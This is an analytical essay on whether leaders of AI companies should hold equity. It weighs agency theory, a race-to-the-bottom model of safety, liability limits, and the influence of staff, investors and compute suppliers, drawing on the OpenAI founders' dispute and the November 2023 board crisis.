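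Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018 and founded xAI, a competing for-profit company, in 2023. According to OpenAI, he repeatedly declined equity in its for-profit arm, and his only comment on the arm's announcement in 2019 was a request to make clear that he had no financial interest in it.

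Musk testified about the dispute in April 2026, saying that the others had gone back on an agreement and really wanted as much ownership as possible, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He expected his own majority to shrink quickly as investors joined. Altman testified in May that Musk had refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. Altman also said that when the founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk replied with something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

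Musk and Altman were opponents in a lawsuit, and OpenAI chose which emails to put on its website. But the private messages were written during the founders' dispute, long before the lawsuit, and they show that people treated control and money as separate demands and were willing to trade one for the other. They give little evidence about caution, because the founders argued about who should be in charge of AGI, and a person may want to be in charge in order to slow it down.

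During Musk's testimony, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that the same was true of xAI, which he had founded despite that risk.

### Private benefits of control

Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for what a person gains from running a company apart from money paid on shares. These benefits include power, status, interesting work and the freedom to carry out one's own plans. Investors don't receive them, so they and the founder can disagree about what the company should do even when both own shares.

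One common example is empire-building. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers tend to grow a company past the size that is best for its shareholders, because growth gives them control of more resources and usually raises their pay. At an AI company, those resources would be chips, data centres and researchers.

Equity can restrain this behaviour. Suppose that buying a rival laboratory would please a chief executive as much as receiving $50 million, but would lower the company's value by $1 billion. An executive who owns 10% of the company would lose $100 million and refuse. One who owns 1% would lose only $10 million and go ahead, as would one who owns no shares and so loses nothing. Taking away a leader's shares therefore removes a reason to hurry, but it also removes a financial loss that can deter the leader from pursuing private benefits at the company's expense.

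In *The founder's dilemma*, business professor Noam Wasserman (2008) writes that founders often have to choose between being "rich" and staying in charge as "king". A start-up that takes on experienced partners and large investors usually becomes more valuable, but those people want shares, board seats and sometimes a new chief executive.

*The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) measured the trade-off using surveys of 6,130 American start-ups in technology and the life sciences, collected between 2005 and 2012. Each company scored one point if its founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Companies were worth 17.1% to 22.0% more for each point of control that the founders had given up. The lower figure comes from following the same companies across repeated surveys, which rules out fixed differences between them, such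 as a better original idea, as the explanation. The pattern was absent in companies up to two years old and appeared from the third year.

One of his examples is Lew Cirne, who founded Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five board seats. The board replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could never have achieved that sale, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his removal. At his next company he avoided outside money for as long as he could, kept control of the board and stayed chief executive.

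Cirne's second choice fits the sceptics' prediction for someone who already has enough money. The survey figures are weaker evidence about motives. Some founders may have kept control only because no investor wanted to take it from them, and investors may have joined companies that already looked likely to succeed. Wasserman used several statistical methods to deal with the first problem, and says his tests don't assume that influence runs in only one direction.

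The results also complicate the claim that a love of control leads to haste. Founders who stayed in charge tended to raise less money and build less valuable companies, which suggests that some were willing to grow slowly. strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value*, a summary of the study, notes that bringing in venture capitalists can increase the pressure to "swing for the fences". A founder who wants to control a small software company can ignore that pressure, but someone who wants a say over AGI can't get it from a small company, because training the best models costs so much. In 2017 Musk offered OpenAI's founders the money they needed in return for control. They refused and then had to raise billions from other investors. Shares with extra votes let a few leaders raise money and still keep control, as Musk does at SpaceX and Anthropic's founders do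 jointly on most matters.

### A race in which nobody owns shares

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of how rivalry alone can lead developers to cut safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and pay plays no part in their decisions. The model has the following parts, with some letters changed here to avoid a clash with the release formula:

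- *n* is the number of teams.
- *k* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.
- *q* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *k* − *q* finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability *q* and causes a disaster otherwise.
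- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth *qe*, so the expected gain is *εqe*/*μ*. The cost is the added chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

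*q* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, they choose complete safety.

With five teams, *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.2, the teams take every precaution and the risk disappears. With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 72% if each team knows its own capability, and to about 67% if every team knows every team's capability. AI companies publish test results for their models, so their situation is closer to the cases in which teams know about capabilities.

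The teams in this model cut safety even though they treat a disaster as a total loss to themselves. Cutting precautions adds danger only if the team wins, which happens one time in five, while the fear of losing is always present. The model is therefore a counterexample to the argument, sometimes made, that nobody who truly feared extinction would hurry for prestige they wouldn't live to enjoy.

Shares can be one source of enmity, because a rival's success lowers their value. Suppose they account for 0.2 of the 0.5 enmity in the example. If every team removed its leaders' equity, enmity would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to about 33%. Partly reducing the desire to win therefore lowers the risk in this model, though it may not change a single release decision. But all the teams in the model have the same enmity, so the result applies to an industry-wide rule and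 doesn't show what happens if one company removes its leader's shares while the others keep theirs.

The model also suggests that founding a company in order to be the safe one can make the race more dangerous, unless the newcomer makes the other teams less anxious to win. When two teams compete with *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, both choose complete safety. If a third team with the same enmity joins, all three choose a safety level of about 0.67, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to a third.

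These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and one disaster, while real companies release many models, learn from accidents and face regulators. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down, although customers may prefer a safer product. Within those limits, the result shows that leaders without shares can still behave dangerously simply because they mind losing. The paper's proposed remedies are building trust between teams, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, none of which involves pay.

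### When caution earns status

Moving fast doesn't always bring a leader power and status, because what earns status depends on whom the leader wants to impress. In September 2026 Pachocki called it "absurd" to race forward at all costs. The same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning, though he said he thought Anthropic was trying its best. A leader can evidently gain respect among AI researchers by warning about the technology. If caution earns enough respect, the *B* in the formula becomes smaller or even negative, and a leader without shares would have good reason to wait.

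But a company can win admiration for caution and for technical achievement at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, three days before Pachocki's warning. Two days after the warning, it announced that an even more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, said that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, Axios reports. A leader who calls for a slowdown gains respect immediately, without giving up the company's lead as delaying a model would. Leaders would gain status from caution more reliably if outsiders could see which launches they had postponed and why.

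Defenders of a no-equity rule can also object that *B* fits any decision a leader makes. If a leader without shares releases a model early, a sceptic can say that the leader values power and status highly, and if the leader waits, that the leader values them little. To be very persuasive, the theory needs some independent measure of how much the leader values them.

One test would compare how long safety testing lasted before launches that came just after a rival's announcement and before other launches. If leaders without shares shortened testing after a rival's announcement as much as leaders with large stakes did, status would be a better explanation than money. The test would be hard to run because very few people run leading AI companies, and the companies seldom publish how long their tests took.

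Even close colleagues can find such motives impossible to work out. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", an engineering term for the quantity a system is designed to minimise. They had worked with him for nearly two years and could question him freely.

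## The case for leaders holding equity

Owning shares can discourage a chief executive from buying a rival the company doesn't need, because the executive would bear part of the loss. It could discourage launching an unsafe model for the same reason. Suppose a faulty model shuts down a country's payment system, and the courts make the company pay for the damage. A leader who owns 10% of the company bears a tenth of the bill, while one who owns no shares may lose the job but bears none of it. Defenders of equity conclude that a leader with a large, lasting stake has a better reason to prevent accidents.

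### Owners pay for their mistakes

The argument comes from agency theory, which studies what happens when one person makes decisions on another's behalf. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gave the theory its best-known form. It opens with Adam Smith's complaint that company directors, as "managers rather of other people's money than of their own", would watch over it less anxiously than owners do.

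Their model starts with a manager who owns a whole company. If this manager spends a dollar of the company's money on a grander office, the manager is a dollar poorer. After selling 5% of the shares, the manager loses only 95 cents of each dollar spent this way, and the new shareholders lose the other five.

Investors expect a manager with a smaller stake to spend more freely, so they pay less for the shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 million while its founder owns all of it, but buyers expect it to be worth $96 million once the founder owns only half. They will pay $48 million for the other half. The founder then has $48 million in cash and $48 million in shares, and so bears the whole $4 million loss. A founder therefore has a reason to keep a large stake, or to accept close supervision, to reassure buyers.

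Jensen and Meckling thought that lost effort was probably a bigger problem than spending on perks such as grand offices, because a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for new ventures or learn about new technologies. At an AI company, a leader with a small stake might avoid the work of investigating an odd test result. But a leader with a large stake would also look harder for new products to sell. Equity makes a leader care about whatever changes the company's value, so it encourages caution only if an accident would greatly reduce that value.

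### The early release with accident costs included

In the earlier example, releasing a model early added $17 billion to the value of an $852 billion company, but that figure left out what an accident would cost the company itself. Suppose the accident, which has a one-in-twenty chance of happening, would cost it $400 billion in compensation, fines and lost customers. The expected cost is $20 billion, so

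*V* = $17 billion − $20 billion = −$3 billion

An early release now makes the company less valuable on average. A leader might value the power and status from releasing early (*B*) at $0.55 billion and give other people's losses a weight (*c*) of 0.01, so that the $50 billion of expected harm counts as $0.5 billion. Without shares, this leader releases the model, because the gain exceeds the weighted harm. With a 3.5% stake, the leader also expects to lose about $0.1 billion on the shares, which reduces the gain to about $0.45 billion, so the leader waits.

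A stake this size is a weak deterrent, because it changes the leader's decision only if power and status are worth between $0.5 billion and about $0.6 billion to them. Someone who owned half the company would expect to lose $1.5 billion, and would wait unless power and status were worth more than $2 billion. The argument therefore favours very large stakes over modest ones.

The result also depends on how much the accident would cost the company. If it would cost less than $340 billion, *V* would be positive and the shares would again give the leader a reason to hurry. Biased judgement could have the same effect. A leader who wrongly put the chance of an accident at one in forty would calculate an expected loss of only $10 billion from an accident, and so an expected net gain of $7 billion from releasing early.

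### A motive that outsiders can understand

Investors, like Altman's co-founders, wanted to understand his motives. By June 2024, some had been pushing for him to take a stake in OpenAI (Holmes, Mascarenhas and Hornstein, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Says Company Could Become Benefit Corporation*). In September, Altman and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff that investors were concerned about his lack of shares (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*). OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said that the board had discussed whether giving Altman equity would help the company and its mission, but had not made a decision.

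The investors' reasoning is common in Silicon Valley. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, said in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024), "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest." An investor who knows a chief executive wants the shares to rise can guess how that person will respond to a takeover offer or a costly lawsuit.

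According to a source cited by Goldman and colleagues, Altman replied that people who didn't understand the "intrinsic motivation of getting to helpful AGI faster" shouldn't be investing. That motive has nothing to do with shares, but it is still a reason to move fast. Two years later, Dina reports, Vanity Fair asked him what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and its share price dropped, and he said, "Then it falls." An investor could take this as independence from the market or as indifference to other people's money. Altman had come to regret taking no shares.

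However, investors and the public want to predict different things about a leader. A leader can reliably make money for investors while taking risks with other people's safety. Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Goldman and colleagues that investors and leaders may begin to put financial returns ahead of AI's long-term effects on society. Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) reported that the plan to give Altman shares also involved ending the nonprofit board's control and trying to lift the cap on investors' returns, changes that could worry the public even if they reassured investors.

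Still, the public gains something when a leader has a plain financial motive, because regulators know how to influence it. A $10 billion fine would cost a leader with a 3.5% stake up to $350 million, but would cost a leader without shares nothing directly. Warnings from leaders who hold shares are also easier to believe. Weiss notes that if profit-seeking founders with superior technical skill warn that a product would do more harm than good, a company's overseers have no apparent reason to doubt them. When a leader without shares asks for a delay, outsiders can't rule out that the leader mainly wants to look responsible.

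### Income from other companies

A leader who gives up shares in an AI company may still own part of its suppliers. Altman, for example, was chairman of the fusion company Helion when it was reportedly doing or discussing business with OpenAI. Lawyers usually worry about such deals when the company overpays, but Weiss points out that even a deal at a fair price gives the leader another way to profit.

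These outside holdings can create worse incentives than equity. If an accident ruins the AI company, its shareholders may lose everything, while a power company that supplied it can sell the electricity to someone else. A leader who owns the power company therefore gains when the AI company expands and loses less when it fails. Outsiders who look only at the AI company's list of shareholders would also think this leader had no financial interest in its growth.

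A leader can hold both kinds of investment, as Brockman does, which weakens this argument. Defenders of equity can answer that someone with a $30 billion stake has less reason to care about a few hundred million dollars from a supplier. But a rule against investing in suppliers would address the problem more directly than granting shares would.

### Who gets the votes

In an ordinary start-up, votes come with shares, so a founder who gives up shares may hand decisions to investors who care less about safety. In 2023, deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups worldwide. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, the units through which large companies invest in start-ups. Only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones, such as early access to technology. An investor who wants a new model for its own products may push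 for faster research regardless of the risk.

Founders' better knowledge of the technology matters most for risks such as an AI system escaping human control. Weiss compares an AI system that controls nuclear missiles with one that chooses songs. Anyone can see that losing control of the missiles would be a catastrophe, but judging how likely that is takes technical skill. The song-chooser is easy to understand, and engineers are no better placed than anyone else to answer the hard question of whether it would gradually narrow people's taste in culture.

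All of this supports letting founders keep their votes, but they could do so without keeping a financial stake, as Anthropic's control share shows. Defenders of equity can reply, using agency theory, that a leader with votes but no financial stake controls the company without sharing in its shareholders' losses. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the leader wants to do with the votes.

### How a cap on gains can discourage caution

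One compromise is to let leaders own shares but cap what they can earn, as OpenAI once did for its investors and staff. Weiss objects to such caps, using the example of an invented start-up called Alpha. Romeo and Juliette each own half of Alpha and expect to sell the company for $100 million. Its managers propose a safety feature that would benefit the public. The feature has an even chance of raising the sale price to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. The average of the two prices is $105 million, so the feature is also a good investment.

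Juliette's gains have no cap. The feature raises her expected payout from $50 million to $52.5 million, so she supports it. Romeo must give anything above his cap to a charity, so his interest depends on where the cap is set.

| Romeo's cap | Payout at the higher price | Payout at the lower price | Average payout | Change from having no feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
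| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $60 million | $45 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |

With a $50 million cap, Romeo would pay half the cost if the feature failed but gain nothing if it succeeded. He would oppose it unless he cared enough about the public to accept an expected loss of $2.5 million. With a $5 million cap, he would have nothing to gain or lose, so he would support it if he cared even slightly about the public. A leader without any shares is in the same position, so the example is an argument only against caps close to what an owner expects to earn.

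A cap can also restrain a reckless owner. Suppose the managers instead propose a rushed launch that would have the same effect on the sale price but endanger the public. Juliette gains from the launch on average, while Romeo, with his $50 million cap, loses. His cap makes him wary of any gamble with the company's value, whether the money goes into safety or speed. Weiss accepts that an effective cap helps where shareholders' interests conflict with society's. The harm he describes arises only where safety would also have made the company more valuable.

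### Accidents larger than the company

The argument from agency theory is weakest for the largest disasters because shareholders have limited liability. They can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Jensen and Meckling observe that this rule shifts the risk to other people without eliminating it. If the $852 billion company in the example caused $1 trillion of harm, its shareholders would lose at most $852 billion. If it caused $10 trillion of harm, their maximum loss would be the same, and victims would recover less than 9% of their losses. A leader with a 3.5% stake would lose about $30 billion in either case, and so would have no financial reason to fear the larger accident more. Shares would also add little reason to avoid an accident that killed everyone, since the leader would die with or without them.

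Jensen and Meckling argue that lenders would not put $100 million into a firm whose owner had invested only $10,000, because the owner would be tempted by projects with huge rewards and little chance of success. The owner would keep most of the winnings while the lenders bore most of the losses. Lenders can refuse, demand higher interest or restrict what the firm does with their money. People whom an AI accident might harm face a similar risk, but they never agreed to it and can't charge the company for it.

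Companies may be unable to pay for much smaller accidents too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but that several start-ups could not and OpenAI might struggle. OpenAI's reported valuation has since risen from $300 billion to $1.25 trillion, so it could probably raise $20 billion now, but the accident in the example would cost twenty times as much.

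Trout also doubts that the ability to pay is the main problem. He suspects that Altman and Musk would act much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. If this intuition is right, the threat of financial loss would do little to restrain either man.

Competitors would also bear some of the cost of an accident. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, would damage the whole industry's reputation, and a leader's shares in one company don't reflect losses at the others. Equity probably gives leaders a stronger reason to prevent faults that hurt paying customers, who can take their business elsewhere, than to prevent accidents that hurt strangers.

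### Selling before the accident

A leader who can sell shares soon after a release may avoid the losses from a later accident. Suppose the early release raises the share price at once, but a dangerous flaw would take three years to be discovered. Investors haven't seen the evaluators' doubts, so the price doesn't reflect them. A leader who sells the whole 3.5% stake in the first year gains about $0.6 billion and bears none of the expected $20 billion cost to the company. Power and status are worth another $0.55 billion to the leader, which brings the total gain to about $1.15 billion, so the leader releases the model.

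Waiting is the better choice only if the leader in the example keeps about 92% of the shares until the danger has passed. Chief executives often leave their jobs before then. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who argues that organisations handle rare disasters badly because managers stay for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter.

### Liability rules and holding periods

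Equity encourages caution only if the company expects to pay for most of the harm it causes, including harm to people who never used its products. The leader in the example waits only if the accident would cost the company at least $370 billion. If victims had to prove that the company was careless, many might receive nothing. Trout favours strict liability for a narrow group of catastrophes, under which the developer would pay even if nobody proved carelessness. But the proposal also limits the total payment, and if that limit were well below $370 billion, the leader's shares would again be a reason to hurry. Courts would also need a way to assign blame when several companies' AI systems caused the harm together. Governments would have to convince shareholders that they would not rescue a company that couldn't pay.

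Compulsory insurance could help with both the company's ability to pay and the leader's short horizon. Existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so Trout proposes requiring insurance that covers catastrophes. If insurers charged more for riskier releases, the company would pay part of the cost immediately, and its profits would fall before the leader could sell their shares. However, $20 billion of cover would pay only about 5% of a $370 billion bill.

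The leader would also need to hold shares rather than options, because the owner of an option can avoid most of a loss. Some pay reformers propose long holding periods, which would have to last until any serious flaw had probably come to light, even if the leader left the company first. The rules would have to stop leaders from buying contracts that pay out when the share price falls, since these would let them keep the shares while passing the risk to someone else.

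## The case that staff, investors and suppliers matter more than the leader's pay

A chief executive without shares still depends on many people who own them, so on this view, removing a leader's shares leaves most of the pressure in place. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified in May 2026 that he had about $7 billion of equity, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. Microsoft's stake was worth $135 billion in October 2025. If a decision raised the value of those holdings by 1%, the three owners would gain about $1.7 billion between them, and Altman would gain nothing directly.

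### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, gives the fullest version of the argument. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use it to describe how public companies gradually give up social commitments that cost them money. Hart and Zingales think many shareholders care about the harm a company causes, but only as far as they feel responsible for it.

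Suppose a company with a million shares, each worth $100, refuses to sell a dangerous product. A bidder who would sell it offers $110 a share. One shareholder would give up $50 to keep the product off the market if the decision were hers alone. But she owns only one share and sees a one-in-a-million chance that it will decide the outcome, so acting on that preference is worth a small fraction of a cent to her. She sells her share for the extra $10. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins even if all of them would have preferred that the company stay as it was.

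Directors who want to keep their jobs can anticipate this and sell the product themselves, which raises the share price and leaves the bidder with nothing to offer. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price, so a company can drift even when nobody is trying to buy it.

A founder who fears the company will drift from its social purpose can write that purpose into the charter, keep shares with extra votes, or give control to a board that shareholders can't replace. All of these take power away from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI chose a nonprofit board, and Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

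According to the Harvard chapter, both companies protected themselves against the wrong people. They were still private, so they did not have many small shareholders who might sell to a bidder. Their engineers and the companies that supplied their computing power could do them the most damage, and both groups held equity.

### Staff and suppliers the company can't replace

The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders". If an ordinary shareholder dislikes a decision and sells, the company carries on. Superstakeholders have the same financial interest in growth, but they can cripple the company by leaving.

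Equity changes what staff want. Suppose a risky launch has a 60% chance of doubling a company's value and a 40% chance of bankrupting it. An office manager who earns only a salary gains nothing if the launch succeeds and loses a job if it fails, and so has good reason to oppose it. An engineer with $2 million of shares would gain $2 million if it succeeds and lose $2 million if it fails, which at those odds is an average gain of $400,000. The engineer also has little fear of unemployment, because rival laboratories compete for people with the same skills.

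AI companies created superstakeholders because, like other start-ups, they had little cash and banks were reluctant to lend to them. Start-ups sometimes pay suppliers in equity for the same reason. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and observers believe much of this was credit for Microsoft's computing services. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers.

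### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. None of those three held OpenAI shares.

On Friday 17 November, the three outsiders and Sutskever removed Altman as chief executive and director. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from OpenAI the same day. In its statement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples.

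Before Altman's removal, many employees were about to sell shares to Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm. After it, investors began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale to Thrive eventually closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, almost 2.8 times its $29 billion valuation the year before.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all of them. Sutskever also signed it and wrote on social media, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions."

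Altman returned as chief executive five days after his removal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Weiss notes that Musk's lawsuit later alleged that Altman had picked the new directors and that Microsoft had approved them.

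### How far the revolt supports the argument

Altman's return to OpenAI is strong evidence that people other than the chief executive can decide what happens to an AI company. He had no direct stake, and the board had full legal authority to dismiss him. That authority was of little use to the directors once the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

Altman's removal gives some support to those who want leaders to hold no equity. Three directors with no shares voted for a decision that put tens of billions of dollars at risk, and directors with large stakes might have been slower to do so. However, they needed Sutskever's vote for a majority, and he did hold equity. His $7 billion stake in 2026 was about 0.8% of OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion. If he owned at least that share in 2023, it would have been worth more than $600 million at the price Thrive later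 paid. He voted for the removal even though it endangered his stake, so equity does not reliably determine how a person votes.

Sutskever's reversal three days later fits the superstakeholder argument better. His stake had not changed, but by Monday nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave. Money may not have been his motive, though. The organisation he had helped build for eight years was about to collapse, and he said he had never meant to harm it.

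Microsoft's offer to hire all the staff made their threat to leave credible. Hundreds of people looking for work separately would have been unsure whether their colleagues would really leave, but the offer let them move together. Microsoft also had its own money at stake. Its share price fell when the news broke, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that the company had been aiming for a $92 billion return on its investment in OpenAI.

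The pending share sale gave employees a financial motive, but it doesn't show how many of them acted on it. Some were probably loyal to Altman, who had led the company through its sudden success. Others may have signed because the board had dismissed a popular leader without saying why. In the letter, employees complained that the directors had told senior staff that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", which was alarming to anyone who believed OpenAI was doing important work. Once most of the company had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out.

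If money was the main motive, employees with a lot of shares to sell should have signed sooner and at a higher rate than recent recruits whose shares had not yet vested. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to test this. But more than 90% of the staff signed, so the difference in rates can't have been very large by the end, which suggests that many people signed for reasons unrelated to the sale.

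It's also unclear how much the dispute had to do with safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's removal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said two months later that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On either account, the staff were defending Altman and had not been asked to choose between an early release and a late one, so their revolt is much better evidence of their power than of how they would use it.

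Employees with shares have sometimes used their influence against their company's commercial interests. In 2018, thousands of Google employees, many of whom received part of their pay in stock, signed a letter opposing the company's work on AI for analysing military drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract for the work. The contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, so the protest cost its signatories almost no money. Staff at a smaller company might be less willing to oppose its main product.

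The Harvard chapter describes its account of the board's defeat as partly speculative. It suggests that the directors misjudged the reaction because they had no shareholders to answer to and were far from daily life at the company. If so, insulating a board from people with financial interests can also leave it badly informed about what those people will do.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees gained power over the board by threatening to leave. At the time, the company was also using employees' shares to control what they said after they left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested, which people normally regard as theirs. The agreement also barred signatories from revealing that it existed, and some staff had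 only seven days to sign it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more capable. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing staff, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth, as a result.

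After Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such provisions. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

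Kokotajlo's refusal shows that a person can risk a large part of their wealth to speak freely. But outsiders heard about him because he refused, and people who signed and kept quiet are much harder to count. The agreements also show how staff equity can weaken safety even if no employee ever asks for a faster release. Staff know the most about a company's testing, and a board, regulator or journalist learns less when former employees could lose a fortune by talking.

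### How an investor can overrule a careful board

Investors, like employees and suppliers, can have power that doesn't appear in a company's charter. Weiss describes how venture capitalists fund a start-up in stages, providing enough money for a year or two and then deciding whether to continue. Their influence grows as the cash runs out. The start-up can look for money elsewhere, but new investors will wonder why the existing ones have stopped paying. An investor in this position can demand an early product release even without a seat on the board.

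Weiss gives an example in which a start-up's board has no financial interest and cares only about the public. The start-up is developing its first product, and a safety feature would make the product worth 10 points more to society but somewhat less profitable. The investor, who cares only about profit, threatens to withhold funding and so close the company unless the board releases the product at once, without the feature. Closing the company is worth zero to society.

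| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What the board would do if left alone | What it does under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing (0) | Release nothing (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

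In the last row, the board gives way because a somewhat unsafe product is still better for society than no product. The board is not greedy or dishonest, and its members own no shares, so removing equity would not change its decision. Weiss points out that only a board determined to minimise risk above all else could ignore such threats, and that such a board would also refuse many products that do more good than harm.

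The size of the effect depends on how much the company needs that particular investor. A start-up with several investors competing to fund it can add the safety feature and take money from another one. By late 2026, the largest AI companies were raising tens of billions of dollars, so a single venture capitalist probably had little influence over them. They depended much more on a few suppliers of computing power.

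OpenAI's current structure may have the same weakness. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 interview, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer said the board committee that could stop a release had four members, all part-time volunteers, and no permanent staff. He feared they might lack the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions of dollars while the company and its investors pressed them to approve it.

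### Anthropic's computing commitments

Long contracts for computing power put pressure on a company whatever its leaders earn. In November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company owes $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026, and expects to incur about half of the total before the end of 2030.

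Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A full year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, which is less than the year's commitments even before salaries. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

Anthropic can't easily cut its computing costs if sales slow. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers. Its customers have committed to far less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, describes the mismatch in *Anthropic's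 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Suppose Anthropic's risk evaluators ask for a three-month delay to a new model, and customers respond by moving a tenth of their spending to a rival. Anthropic loses about $1.7 billion of revenue but still owes the same amount for reserved computing. Its chief executive would face this shortfall even after giving away every share.

Some of the suppliers, including Amazon and Google, also hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. They cannot vote in board elections, but Anthropic still needs their data centres, and they still want to sell it more computing power.

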